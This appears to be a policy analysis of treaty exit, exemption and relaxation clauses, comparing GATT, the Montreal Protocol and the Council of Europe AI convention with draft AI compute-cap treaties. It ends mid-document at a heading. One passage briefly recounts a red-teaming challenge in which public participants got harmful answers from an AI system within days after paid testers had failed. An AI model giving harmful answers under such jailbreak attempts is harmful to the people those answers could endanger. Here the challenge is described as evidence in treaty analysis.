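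China objects to the transfer of nuclear-powered submarines to Australia and wants all members of the International Atomic Energy Agency to negotiate the rules. Its rivalry with Australia's allies gives it other reasons to object, but the precedent is a concern whatever China's motives. A state that enriches its own uranium could announce a submarine programme and remove the material from inspection years before it had a submarine. Iran told the agency in 2018 that it planned to build naval reactors. The arrangement with Australia would be safe for other states to copy if it released fuel only when the reactor was ready for installation and let inspectors count the fuel before and after, rather than relying on trust in Australia.

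### The trade exception that each state judges for itself

Article XXI of the GATT allows a party to take any action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials or military supplies, or take place during war or another emergency in international relations. A state that uses this exception owes its trading partners no compensation, unlike one that uses the treaty's safeguard clause.

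During the drafting of GATT's security exception in 1947, an American delegate warned that it should not be so wide that countries could use it for commercial protection, nor so tight that it ruled out real security measures. For decades governments mostly avoided testing it. Sweden stretched it in 1975, when it limited shoe imports on the ground that it needed a domestic industry to supply boots in an emergency.

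In 2016 Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization. Russia invoked Article XXI and said the panel hearing the case had no power to review its decision. In April 2019, in the first ruling on the article, the panel disagreed and divided the question into three parts.

- The panel itself determines whether there is a war or other emergency, as a matter of fact.
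- The state defines its essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and explain them clearly enough for others to see that they are real.
- The state decides which measures are necessary, but there must be a plausible connection between the measures and those interests.

The panel conducted the review Ukraine had argued for, but ruled in Russia's favor. It found that there had been an emergency in Russia's relations with Ukraine since 2014, and that the restrictions were plausibly connected to it.

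The United States, a third party to the dispute, rejected the panel's approach. It argued that the words "it considers" apply to the whole provision, including whether an emergency exists, so a panel can only record that a state has invoked the exception. An injured trading partner could still seek to rebalance its concessions. The panel replied that the list of permitted situations would then have no effect, since a state could declare that it was in one of them. The panel's reading of the list is the better one, though the American view is closer to what governments will accept.

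WTO panels applied the same test to the United States in 2022. They held that worldwide overproduction of steel was not an emergency in international relations, so Article XXI did not justify the American tariffs of 2018. The United States refused to comply and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body. That body had been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of its members, so the rulings never became binding.

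Lawyers who think a party must invoke the extraordinary-events clause of an arms control treaty in good faith want a similar test. The trade cases show that a tribunal can apply one without second-guessing a state's whole defence policy, but also that a government determined to judge for itself can ignore the ruling.

### Exemptions that others must renew

The Montreal Protocol has a stricter system for the chemicals it phases out. In 1992 its parties agreed that a use is essential only if health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and no acceptable alternative is technically and economically feasible. Even then, a party may produce more of the chemical only if it has taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and if recycled or stored supplies are insufficient.

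A government that wants an exemption has to nominate the use and the quantity it needs. A panel of technical experts reviews the request, and the parties decide at their annual meeting. They grant a set number of tonnes for a specific year, so the exemption ends unless the government applies again.

The main beneficiaries were people with asthma, whose inhalers used CFCs to deliver the medicine. As companies gradually developed inhalers with other propellants, the exemptions shrank, and they ended in the mid-2010s. The reviewers could also reject requests for exemptions. For 1994, the parties allowed industrialised countries no new production of halons, a group of fire-extinguishing chemicals, because existing stocks could meet the need.

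The test for methyl bromide, a pesticide, was looser and led to larger exemptions. Governments could claim a critical use if losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market. The United States received an exemption for 2005 equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, although industrialised countries were supposed to have stopped using the chemical by then. Annual review still reduced the exemptions, and the last American one was for 2016.

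This system works only if applicants are willing to disclose details of their work. An inhaler maker could show experts its sales and its progress with substitutes at little risk, but a government seeking an exemption for military work would have to describe that work to its rivals, which is what it wants a carve-out to avoid.

### What the European AI convention leaves out

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Its parties must ensure that activities throughout the life of an AI system are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024), though Article 3 narrows this duty. The treaty does not cap computation or ban particular systems.

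| Subject | What remains of the duty | Who decides | What other parties learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | A party need not apply the convention to activities related to protecting its security interests | The party | Nothing, unless it volunteers the information |
| National defence | None, because the subject is outside the convention | The party, in practice | Nothing |
| Research and development | None until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | The party | Relevant information about research risks, "as appropriate" |
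| Private companies | The party must address the risks, by applying the convention's rules or by "other appropriate measures" | The party | A public declaration and regular reports |

The convention contains an understanding that security activities will comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. This preserves a party's existing duties but adds none. The exclusion is also broader than the one in the EU's AI Act. According to an EU document reproduced by EU Monitor, the Act leaves out systems that states use *exclusively* for national security. The convention requires only that an activity be "related to" security interests, so a party could invoke the exclusion for a system that its police and intelligence service share.

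The research exclusion would cover much of what a limit on AI training is meant to control. A developer could train a very large model in private, and the convention would apply only if testing the model could affect people's rights or if the system became available for use.

Article 34 forbids all reservations except one for federal states. But the choice on companies has an effect similar to a reservation, since it lets parties take on different duties under the same treaty. A party can change its declaration at any time. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces the three declarations that signatories had made by late October 2026. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" and did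 not specify them.

### How negotiators traded the exclusions

*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) explains that the public records of the plenary meetings do not show what individual governments wanted, and that the drafting group met in confidence. The fullest account is in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025). Hoxtell spoke to seven people, including a government negotiator, a European Commission official and a civil society representative. With so few sources, some of the motives he reports may be ones the participants preferred to remember instead of their actual motives.

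The United States and the EU each wanted the convention to cover something the other wanted to exclude. The Commission wanted it to apply to companies by default but let states exempt them. American officials said they could accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working on their behalf. Congress had not passed a general law on AI, and the Biden administration's executive order applied largely to federal agencies. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position. Governments agreed that each party could choose how to cover companies, and the Commission secured a requirement that each party declare its choice.

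The two sides reversed roles on national security. Hoxtell reports that American officials wanted the convention to cover national security, so that governments that abuse human rights could not join and then exempt their worst practices. The European Commission had no mandate to agree. EU countries had insisted on a security exclusion in the AI Act, and the EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The Americans eventually conceded.

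The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence because the Council's statute puts defence outside the organisation's work. The European Commission (2025) noted this when it proposed that the EU join the convention.

### One ratification in two years

To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, so the convention was not in force.

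The EU deposited that ratification on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU counts towards the five required ratifications but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because it is not a member. No EU country has signed separately, so among the present signatories those three must come from fifteen other European states, including Britain, Switzerland, Ukraine, Andorra and San Marino. If three of them and one other signatory ratified by 15 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

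This threshold gives no state a veto, but it does not require any major developer of AI to ratify. The convention could enter into force with the EU, Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino as its only parties. China did not take part in the negotiations, and the United States has signed but not ratified.

### The critics and the case for the compromise

Critics object to how Article 3 treats the private sector. Babická and Giacomin (2024) point out in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* that neither the convention nor its explanatory report defines the "other appropriate measures" that a party may use for companies. Karine Caunes, European director of the policy group CAIDP, regretted in its *statement on AI Committee draft recommendation for Council of Europe AI Treaty* that the text did not fully cover private systems, which she considered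 the most influential.

Critics of the convention's security exemption compare it with older human rights treaties, which let a state restrict certain rights for national security only if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. The campaign group ECNL (2023) argued during the negotiations that a blanket exemption was therefore unjustifiable. Francesca Fanucci, one of its legal experts, said the convention's wording was so "fraught with caveats" that it raised serious doubts about enforcement, according to SecurityWeek. Babická and Giacomin argue that the European Convention on Human Rights continues to apply in war, so the Council of Europe's lack of authority over defence policy did not require it to leave defence out of the AI convention completely.

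The comparison with older treaties is persuasive, but those treaties also limit the harm, because the European Court of Human Rights can still examine a member state's use of AI for surveillance even where the new convention does not apply. The court has no such power over the United States, Canada or Japan. The critics' complaint about research is weaker, since Babická and Giacomin describe the exclusion without mentioning that risky testing remains covered.

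Defenders reply that states would otherwise have stayed away. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU countries preferred wide participation to a more ambitious text, and their companies would have to follow the AI Act anyway. According to Stoyanova, a feasibility study for the Council of Europe had also predicted that more states would accept a convention of broad principles. Parties have to accept little new law. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) says that the convention creates no new human rights and that a party may meet its duties through laws it already has.

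The signatures only partly support this reply. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate the convention. Five of them (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) have signed it, but none has ratified it. Hoxtell thinks the United States is highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump, so the concession on companies has so far led it to sign but to take on few obligations.

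The security exclusion has achieved more than the flexibility on companies, because the EU could not have agreed to the treaty without it and is the only signatory that has ratified. None of the states that asked for the flexibility has ratified, so the treaty binds only a signatory that had wanted to cover companies from the start. Two years is a short time for ratification, though, and Britain, Canada or Japan may still follow.

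## Conditional clauses in draft AI treaties

The Council of Europe's convention does not limit the size of the AI systems its parties may train. Researchers and campaigners have proposed treaties that would, with several conditional clauses borrowed from arms control.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) contains a complete draft treaty of fourteen articles, partly modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a later proposal for a "conditional" treaty, under which states would pause the development of an AI system if public safety institutes found its risks unacceptable. This proposal is a list of provisions, not a full treaty text.

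The most detailed draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks) until they can do so safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the text and defend each article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a similar limit on AI development and asks when the parties should loosen it.

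| Clause | Compute cap treaty (2023) | Conditional treaty (2025) | MIRI agreement (2025) | Five-year cap (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | No training above 10^24 operations, and no human-level AI at any scale | Audits above a threshold, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | No training above 10^24 operations, and limits on research | A cap on training compute, raised in steps |
| Entry into force | 60 days after the second ratification | Not specified | No threshold in the closing articles | Not specified; assumes that NATO members and China join |
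| Duration | No end date | Not specified | Unlimited | Five years, plus two if the parties agree |
| Exit | Extraordinary events, six months' notice | Not specified | Extraordinary events, twelve months' notice, loss of chips | Extraordinary events, four months' notice |
| Who changes the limits | A future agency, with yearly reviews by the parties | Safety institutes | The United States and China, by consensus | The parties, on a new organisation's proposal |
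| Carve-outs | None for states | None, even for an international laboratory | Safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medicine and other approved uses | Not specified |
| What loosens the limits | Compelling evidence that the agency can build advanced AI safely | Not specified | Nothing in the articles on duration and revision | Conditions that the parties agree on later |

A cap of 10^24 operations is low. MIRI estimates that developers used four to five times as much computation to train DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models available in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows at what scale AI becomes dangerous, and because better methods let developers achieve more each year with the same computation.

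### Starting the treaty and changing its limits

Miotti's treaty would enter into force after any two states had ratified it, so no government could block it, but the first two parties might own no advanced chips. If one small country had already ratified, an American ratification would put the treaty into force and bind the United States but not China. The two powers could avoid this by ratifying on the same day, as they did with the Paris Agreement, but the treaty does not require them to.

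The closing articles of the MIRI agreement mention entry into force but do not specify the conditions for it. If negotiators left the text that way, the general rule would apply, and the agreement would enter into force only once every negotiating state had consented to be bound. The MIRI paper puts more weight on a gradual approach, in which the United States and China start with joint declarations, then notify each other of large training runs and test ways of checking how chips are used. They accept the cap only after that.

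The drafts also give different bodies the power to change the limits. Under Miotti's draft, the parties review the cap every year, and an international agency would adjust it and could eventually lift it. But the treaty only obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith to create this agency, so it might never exist. The treaty also separately prohibits human-level AI at any scale. It has no article on amendment, so even if the agency lifted the cap, this prohibition would remain until the parties agreed to change it.

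In the MIRI agreement, the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can amend any article by consensus, and the amendment takes effect for every party. Article XIV of an earlier version protected other countries better because it required every party to accept an amendment, although a change the Council recommended would pass if no party rejected it within 90 days.

The later version of the MIRI agreement lets two governments rewrite the obligations of all the others. This goes well beyond the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, which covers only chemicals the protocol already lists. A smaller country that disliked an amendment could only withdraw, which would have severe consequences under the agreement.

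The draft treaty lets a technical body authorise training above the cap for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director considers safe, unless the United States or China objects. These exemptions, like those in the ozone treaty, need other governments' approval, but the draft does not require them to be necessary or to expire each year.

Even below the cap, any run above 10^22 operations requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, after the developer has disclosed its code and data. A French hospital group training a large diagnostic system would therefore need the consent of two foreign governments. The approval requirement is a strong safeguard against secret work, but either country's inspectors could also use it to hold back a competitor.

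### A pause that safety institutes trigger

Under the conditional treaty, public AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and test every model above it at intervals during development for misuse, malfunction and loss of human control. Development could continue unless the institutes determined that the risk was unacceptable, in which case participating states would have to ensure that the developer paused.

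Formally, this takes the decision away from the state that would benefit from continuing. But the institutes are national public bodies, and the proposal does not specify which of them decides when they disagree. If only the American institute judges American models, the clause is nearly self-judging. If the Chinese institute can also stop those models, a rival government gains a veto over American companies.

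The burden of proof is also unclear. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but would require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. Inconclusive tests would stop development under the first standard and allow it under the second. Such results would be common, because evaluators cannot yet give firm assurances that a system is safe. For example, a model that fails to answer dangerous biology questions is probably no help to a terrorist, but one that answers them correctly may not be much help either.

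In a late 2024 article for Time, the Existential Risk Observatory, the nonprofit behind the proposal, suggested an earlier version with a numerical limit. A laboratory could build general AI if it could show that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 percent a year. The Observatory described this as the threshold that society accepts for nuclear reactors. The American goal for reactor core damage that Scholefield and her co-authors cite is 0.01 percent, five times as high. Either figure would be clear enough for a treaty, but current tests could not show that an AI system met it.

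The proposal has no clauses on entry into force, duration or withdrawal. It also does not specify what would end a pause, though presumably the institutes would have to change their assessment. If the final treaty had the same gaps, one negotiating state could keep it from entering into force, and a party would have no clear right to withdraw.

### How a state would leave the MIRI agreement

Article XV of the MIRI agreement uses the standard extraordinary-events wording and then adds requirements for which the authors found no ready precedent.

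1. The departing state gives the technical body twelve months' notice.
2. During those months, it helps inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves.
3. It hands over its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips to control that the Executive Council approves, or makes them permanently inoperable.
4. After it has left, other states may still take "protective actions" against it if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

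A cluster counts as large if its computing capacity exceeds that of sixteen H100s, widely used Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. *Article XV* of the earlier version contained the same terms, but an international agency would have supervised them.

Protective actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, a state must first try other means, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The attacking state must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a permitted strike or treat it as aggression.

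The withdrawing state has to give up its chips because modern chips are so fast. By the paper's figures, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in less than three hours, and 1,000 could do so in about twelve days. If a state could leave with its data centres intact, twelve months' notice would delay a prohibited training run by a year but not prevent it.

These terms also make leaving the treaty very expensive. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s are worth about $3 billion. A country that makes advanced chips would also lose much of that industry.

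### Whether this is still a right to leave

Under the MIRI agreement, a member that withdrew because an outsider was overtaking it would first have to disable the chips it needed to catch up. It would be safer staying and pressing the other members to act against the outsider. The withdrawal clause keeps the wording of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but the requirement to disable chips removes most of the protection the clause would otherwise give a member.

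The MIRI agreement also places unusually heavy duties on former members. It sets no date after which they could build large data centres without risking attack, whereas the Energy Charter Treaty's survival clause expires after twenty years.

The threat of force raises a separate legal problem. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter recognises this right in response to an armed attack, and training an AI system is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading. The Charter also takes precedence over other treaties, so the parties could not make such strikes lawful just by agreeing among themselves to allow them.

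The authors reply that the agreement needs barriers to withdrawal because one country's departure could lead others to follow. They argue that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, whether or not its builder is a party. The agreement already denies unsupervised AI chips to states that never join, and exposes them to the same protective actions as states that withdraw. A state that leaves is therefore treated like any other outsider. It gives up its right to AI infrastructure and would have to negotiate separately for anything better. The authors also argue that stating the threat of protective action openly makes it a stronger deterrent and allows the treaty to restrict how states carry it out.

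This reply is consistent, but it confirms the objection. A state that withdraws can leave the treaty's meetings and procedures but not the limit on AI, which is what a government would most want to escape. Joining on these terms takes away little that a government would want to keep if it shares the view of superintelligence behind the treaty. A government that doesn't share that view has good reason to refuse to join, although it would face much the same restrictions outside the treaty. The exit term therefore depends on a coalition strong enough to impose the agreement on outsiders.

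It would be hardest to apply to the two states that matter most. The Executive Council decides by consensus, and neither the article on the Council nor the one on withdrawal suspends a member's vote during its notice period, so China could give notice and then block any decision about where its chips should go. Inspections of suspected secret sites also need the Council's consensus. If China kept its chips, the remaining option would be to attack a nuclear-armed country.

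The paper acknowledges that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, citing North Korea, and describes stronger barriers that were left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. They could also place important data centres in third countries. A departing state could not easily defeat these arrangements by refusing to cooperate, but its rivals would have power over its economy from the day it joined.

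### How Finke grades relaxation conditions

A relaxation condition is one that, once met, loosens the limits an agreement sets. Finke compares possible conditions for a cap signed by NATO's members and China. He assumes that some countries outside the agreement have a weaker but real ability to develop advanced AI. He also assumes that no party can shut down another's chips, so the parties comply mainly to protect their reputations. He uses four criteria:

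- *accuracy*, or whether the condition tracks the real level of risk, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it;
- *verifiability*, or whether all parties can tell that it has been met;
- *preservation of sovereignty*, or whether a state keeps a plausible way out if its own assessment changes;
- *precedent*, or whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

He gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

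| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A record free of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint project run by many states | Medium | High | Low | Low |
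| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are one researcher's judgements, and they are not fully consistent. The paper's text rates the precedent for having no condition as low, but its table rates it as medium. Finke does not add up the grades, but if they are turned into a rough score, the ranking depends on how the criteria are weighted. If high counts as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, and all four criteria count equally, the fixed time limit comes first with 9 points. If accuracy counts four times, sovereignty three times and verifiability twice, progress in preparedness comes first with 23 points, and the time limit scores 19.

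Preparedness covers both research on making AI safe and society's ability to cope with AI. Deciding when there has been enough progress is difficult. The parties could ask a council of experts whether lifting the cap would substantially raise the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years. But governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious, and would then see the council as a threat to their sovereignty.

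A treaty could allow its parties to raise a cap once a system passes a specific test. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers. None of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had used the first result as its condition, the parties would have raised the cap relying on a defence that soon failed.

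An incident-based condition would give the parties something to measure. One database counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them involving malicious actors. But a good record while the cap was in force would be weak evidence about the more powerful systems that would follow, and anyone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident. A condition that required a joint global project would give a veto to any country whose participation was essential.

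If a treaty has no conditional clause, its parties must rely on general treaty law. Finke suggests that a non-party's progress in AI could then count as a fundamental change of circumstances and release them from the treaty, but that rule excludes changes the parties foresaw.

### Four months' notice

Finke derives his notice period from how fast an outsider could catch up. He imagines a country that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The members need to be free of the cap before the data centre is finished. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, while the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one would take twelve. Finke uses the shorter time and recommends four months' notice.

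Finke proposes a four-month notice period for withdrawal. Most of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied have longer periods, and four months is at the 28th percentile. Finke's proposal is a month longer than the three months that Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. His appendix incorrectly gives that treaty's period as six months.

The calculation includes no time for detection. If the members noticed the construction a month late, the outsider would be ready a month before they were free. Finke notes that reliable monitoring of chips outside the treaty would change the calculation, since members could then detect the threat in advance.

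It also assumes a high cap, roughly the computation that one American data centre contributes to a leading training run. Under the MIRI agreement's much lower cap, an outsider would need only about 1,000 H100s running for twelve days. Those chips would draw less than a megawatt and could fit in an existing building. Finke acknowledges that construction times could be shorter at the smallest scale an agreement restricts, in which case four months would be too long by his own reasoning.

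His four-month notice period and MIRI's twelve-month one address different dangers. A short period helps a member that must respond quickly to an outsider, while a long one gives the remaining parties time to disable the chips of a member that wants to race. Since one period cannot do both well, negotiators could set a short one for withdrawals that follow verified construction by an outsider and a long one for all others. Someone other than the departing state would then have to verify the construction.

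Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no one outside the treaty had a realistic chance of developing advanced AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington naval treaty and the disputes over later withdrawals. The naval treaty is weak support for leaving it out, since Japan lawfully ended that treaty for all five parties.

### Five years plus two

Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. During that time, the parties would establish an organisation to propose relaxation conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The conditions would take effect only if the parties accepted them. If the parties could not agree by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

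He adapts this approach from the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states mainly to research, and the binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, he would impose the limits immediately and leave only the conditions for relaxing them to be decided later.

Whichever party least wanted the cap would then have a strong position in the fifth year, much as on New START's last day. That party could reject both the proposed conditions and the extension, and the limits would end without its having to withdraw. Finke warns that AI developers who expect a time limit to run out will use the remaining time to prepare. He also suggests a variation in which only some parties would have to agree before moving to the next phase. This would prevent a single party from blocking the conditions, but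 the United States and China are unlikely to accept being outvoted.

The cap would also become less effective before it expired. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at an unchanged cap would achieve what would have required 243 times as much computation at the start. MIRI's draft restricts research partly for this reason. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under a compute cap, so the parties might have to lower it for some years before they could consider raising it.

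### Whether to settle the end in advance

MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades. Its possible conditions for lifting the halt include a research field with years of success in making AI systems pursue their intended goals, expert consensus that the field's methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. But MIRI leaves the details open and puts none of these conditions in the articles on duration and revision. It argues that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short, whereas leaders could always end a longer one early. Anthony Aguirre, whom Finke cites, goes further and argues that some levels of AI should never be developed, in which case no condition for relaxing the restrictions would be appropriate.

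Finke replies, in effect, that governments will not give up large economic benefits without a plausible way to recover them. He reports that some people see the lack of agreement on how a halt would end as an obstacle to any treaty. The MIRI agreement's voting rule strengthens his case because every amendment needs consensus on the Executive Council. The United States or China could therefore keep the halt in place for its own advantage after everyone else thought the danger had passed.

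A long halt could also delay its own end, because some safety research needs large experiments on capable systems, and MIRI's draft would restrict both training and research into better methods. A new government might abandon the agreement before anyone had solved the safety problem. The exception for safety evaluations partly addresses the delay, because the technical body could approve experiments above the cap. But researchers would need approval for each experiment, and either leading power could veto it.

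Conditions written now might omit a danger that nobody has recognised, or demand a proof of safety that turns out to be impossible. Companies would also try to meet the wording of the test, whether or not that made their systems safer. A later body would know more, so Finke, too, declines to recommend specific conditions and leaves the choice to a new organisation.

The two sides therefore disagree less about the content of the conditions than about what should happen if they are not met. If the parties never agree, the limits in MIRI's draft continue, while Finke's expire. A government should prefer MIRI's approach if it mainly fears a premature return to racing, and Finke's if it mainly fears permanent restraint.

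Miotti's draft takes a middle position on how much to specify. It names the body that would lift the cap and requires "compelling evidence" of safety, but it leaves the tests for later. A public statement of late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, was less specific. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, but it did not name anyone who could declare these conditions met.

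Finke suggests asking AI experts in the United States and China which risks they consider most serious and which remedies look promising. He expects such a survey would now produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. If he is right, the organisation he proposes would have five years to find a consensus that even specialists have not yet reached.

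## Testing the precedents on a treaty limiting AI training

Researchers and campaigners, not governments, wrote the drafts that contain these clauses. No treaty limiting AI training was in force in October 2026, and diplomatic announcements since then have not created one.

### What governments and companies have agreed

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). After President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington the same week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents' next meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected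 the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The two countries had also agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Bessent said in a television interview that Trump and Xi agreed at that meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks included the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would set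 up "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details or date (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The two expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The talks have not slowed the competition. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

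On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. They use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly about standards. The accord needs no exit clause, because a company can skip the controls and audits without violating it.

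On 30 November Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on more capable ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined possible US legislation the same day. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

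### A trial treaty and the speed of AI

Suppose the United States and China nevertheless agree on a compute cap that other states may join. Inspectors may visit large data centres, a joint commission handles disputes, and a party may withdraw on six months' notice because of extraordinary events. The treaty enters into force once both powers and a few named states have ratified it. The named states matter because a real agreement would depend on other countries that host chips, cloud services and training capacity, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*.

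Notice periods and waiting periods are useful only if little changes before they end. One measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a system can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take to do them. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) give a doubling time of roughly four months. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/4) in *m* months.

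| Delay | Where it comes from | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Snapback of sanctions on Iran | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | Non-Proliferation Treaty; naval escalator clause of 1936 | 1.7 times |
| 4 months | Finke's proposal for a compute cap | 2 times |
| 6 months | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | MIRI's draft agreement | 8 times |
| 27 months | Vienna Convention procedure, if a party objects and the dispute goes to conciliation | 108 times |

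If the best system could complete ten-hour tasks when a party gave notice, its successors would complete 17-hour tasks three months later and 80-hour tasks, about two working weeks, after a year.

A compute cap would stop the larger training runs that produced part of the recent growth, so the parties' own systems should improve more slowly than the table implies. The table fits an outsider better, but even an outsider might slow down after catching up with the capped developers, because it would have less to copy. Followers save effort by learning from the leaders' models and reusing methods that the leaders have already proven. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them.

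### An outsider nears the cap

In the first event, a country outside the treaty has bought enough chips for a training run at the cap and is building a data centre for them. The country doesn't have to give the parties any information, so they have to rely on satellites, intelligence and sales records, much as the naval powers relied on reports of Japanese battleships. The joint commission could meet within days. The parties might first offer the country membership or cut off its supply of chips.

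If that failed, the next step would depend on the treaty's text. Under an escalator clause like the one from 1936, a party would announce the higher limit it wanted. Three months later the old cap would lapse unless the parties had agreed on a new one, but inspections would continue. If the treaty had only a withdrawal clause, a party would have to give six months' notice and would then lose the inspections as well. If it had neither, the general rule on changed circumstances would probably not release a party, because the parties had foreseen the event.

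Whether a six-month notice period is short enough depends on how far behind the outsider starts. Suppose the cap stops the parties' progress, while an outsider six months behind keeps advancing at the parties' old pace. The outsider would catch up in six months, so a party that wanted to be free by then would have to give notice on the treaty's first day. If the outsider started 13 months behind, the party would have seven months to decide. The clause's usual wording also fits this case poorly because it refers to harm already done. An outsider still approaching the cap may not have done any, though a worried government would probably decide that it had.

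The naval precedent has a further weakness. A larger battleship was a defence against another large battleship, so raising the limit at least helped the parties defend themselves. If the United States and China adopted a cap because they feared losing control of advanced AI, training larger systems in response to a country outside the treaty would add to that danger. An escalator clause makes sense if the parties mainly fear falling behind, but if they mainly fear the technology itself, they would do better to keep the cap and put pressure on the outside country.

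### One party stops admitting inspectors

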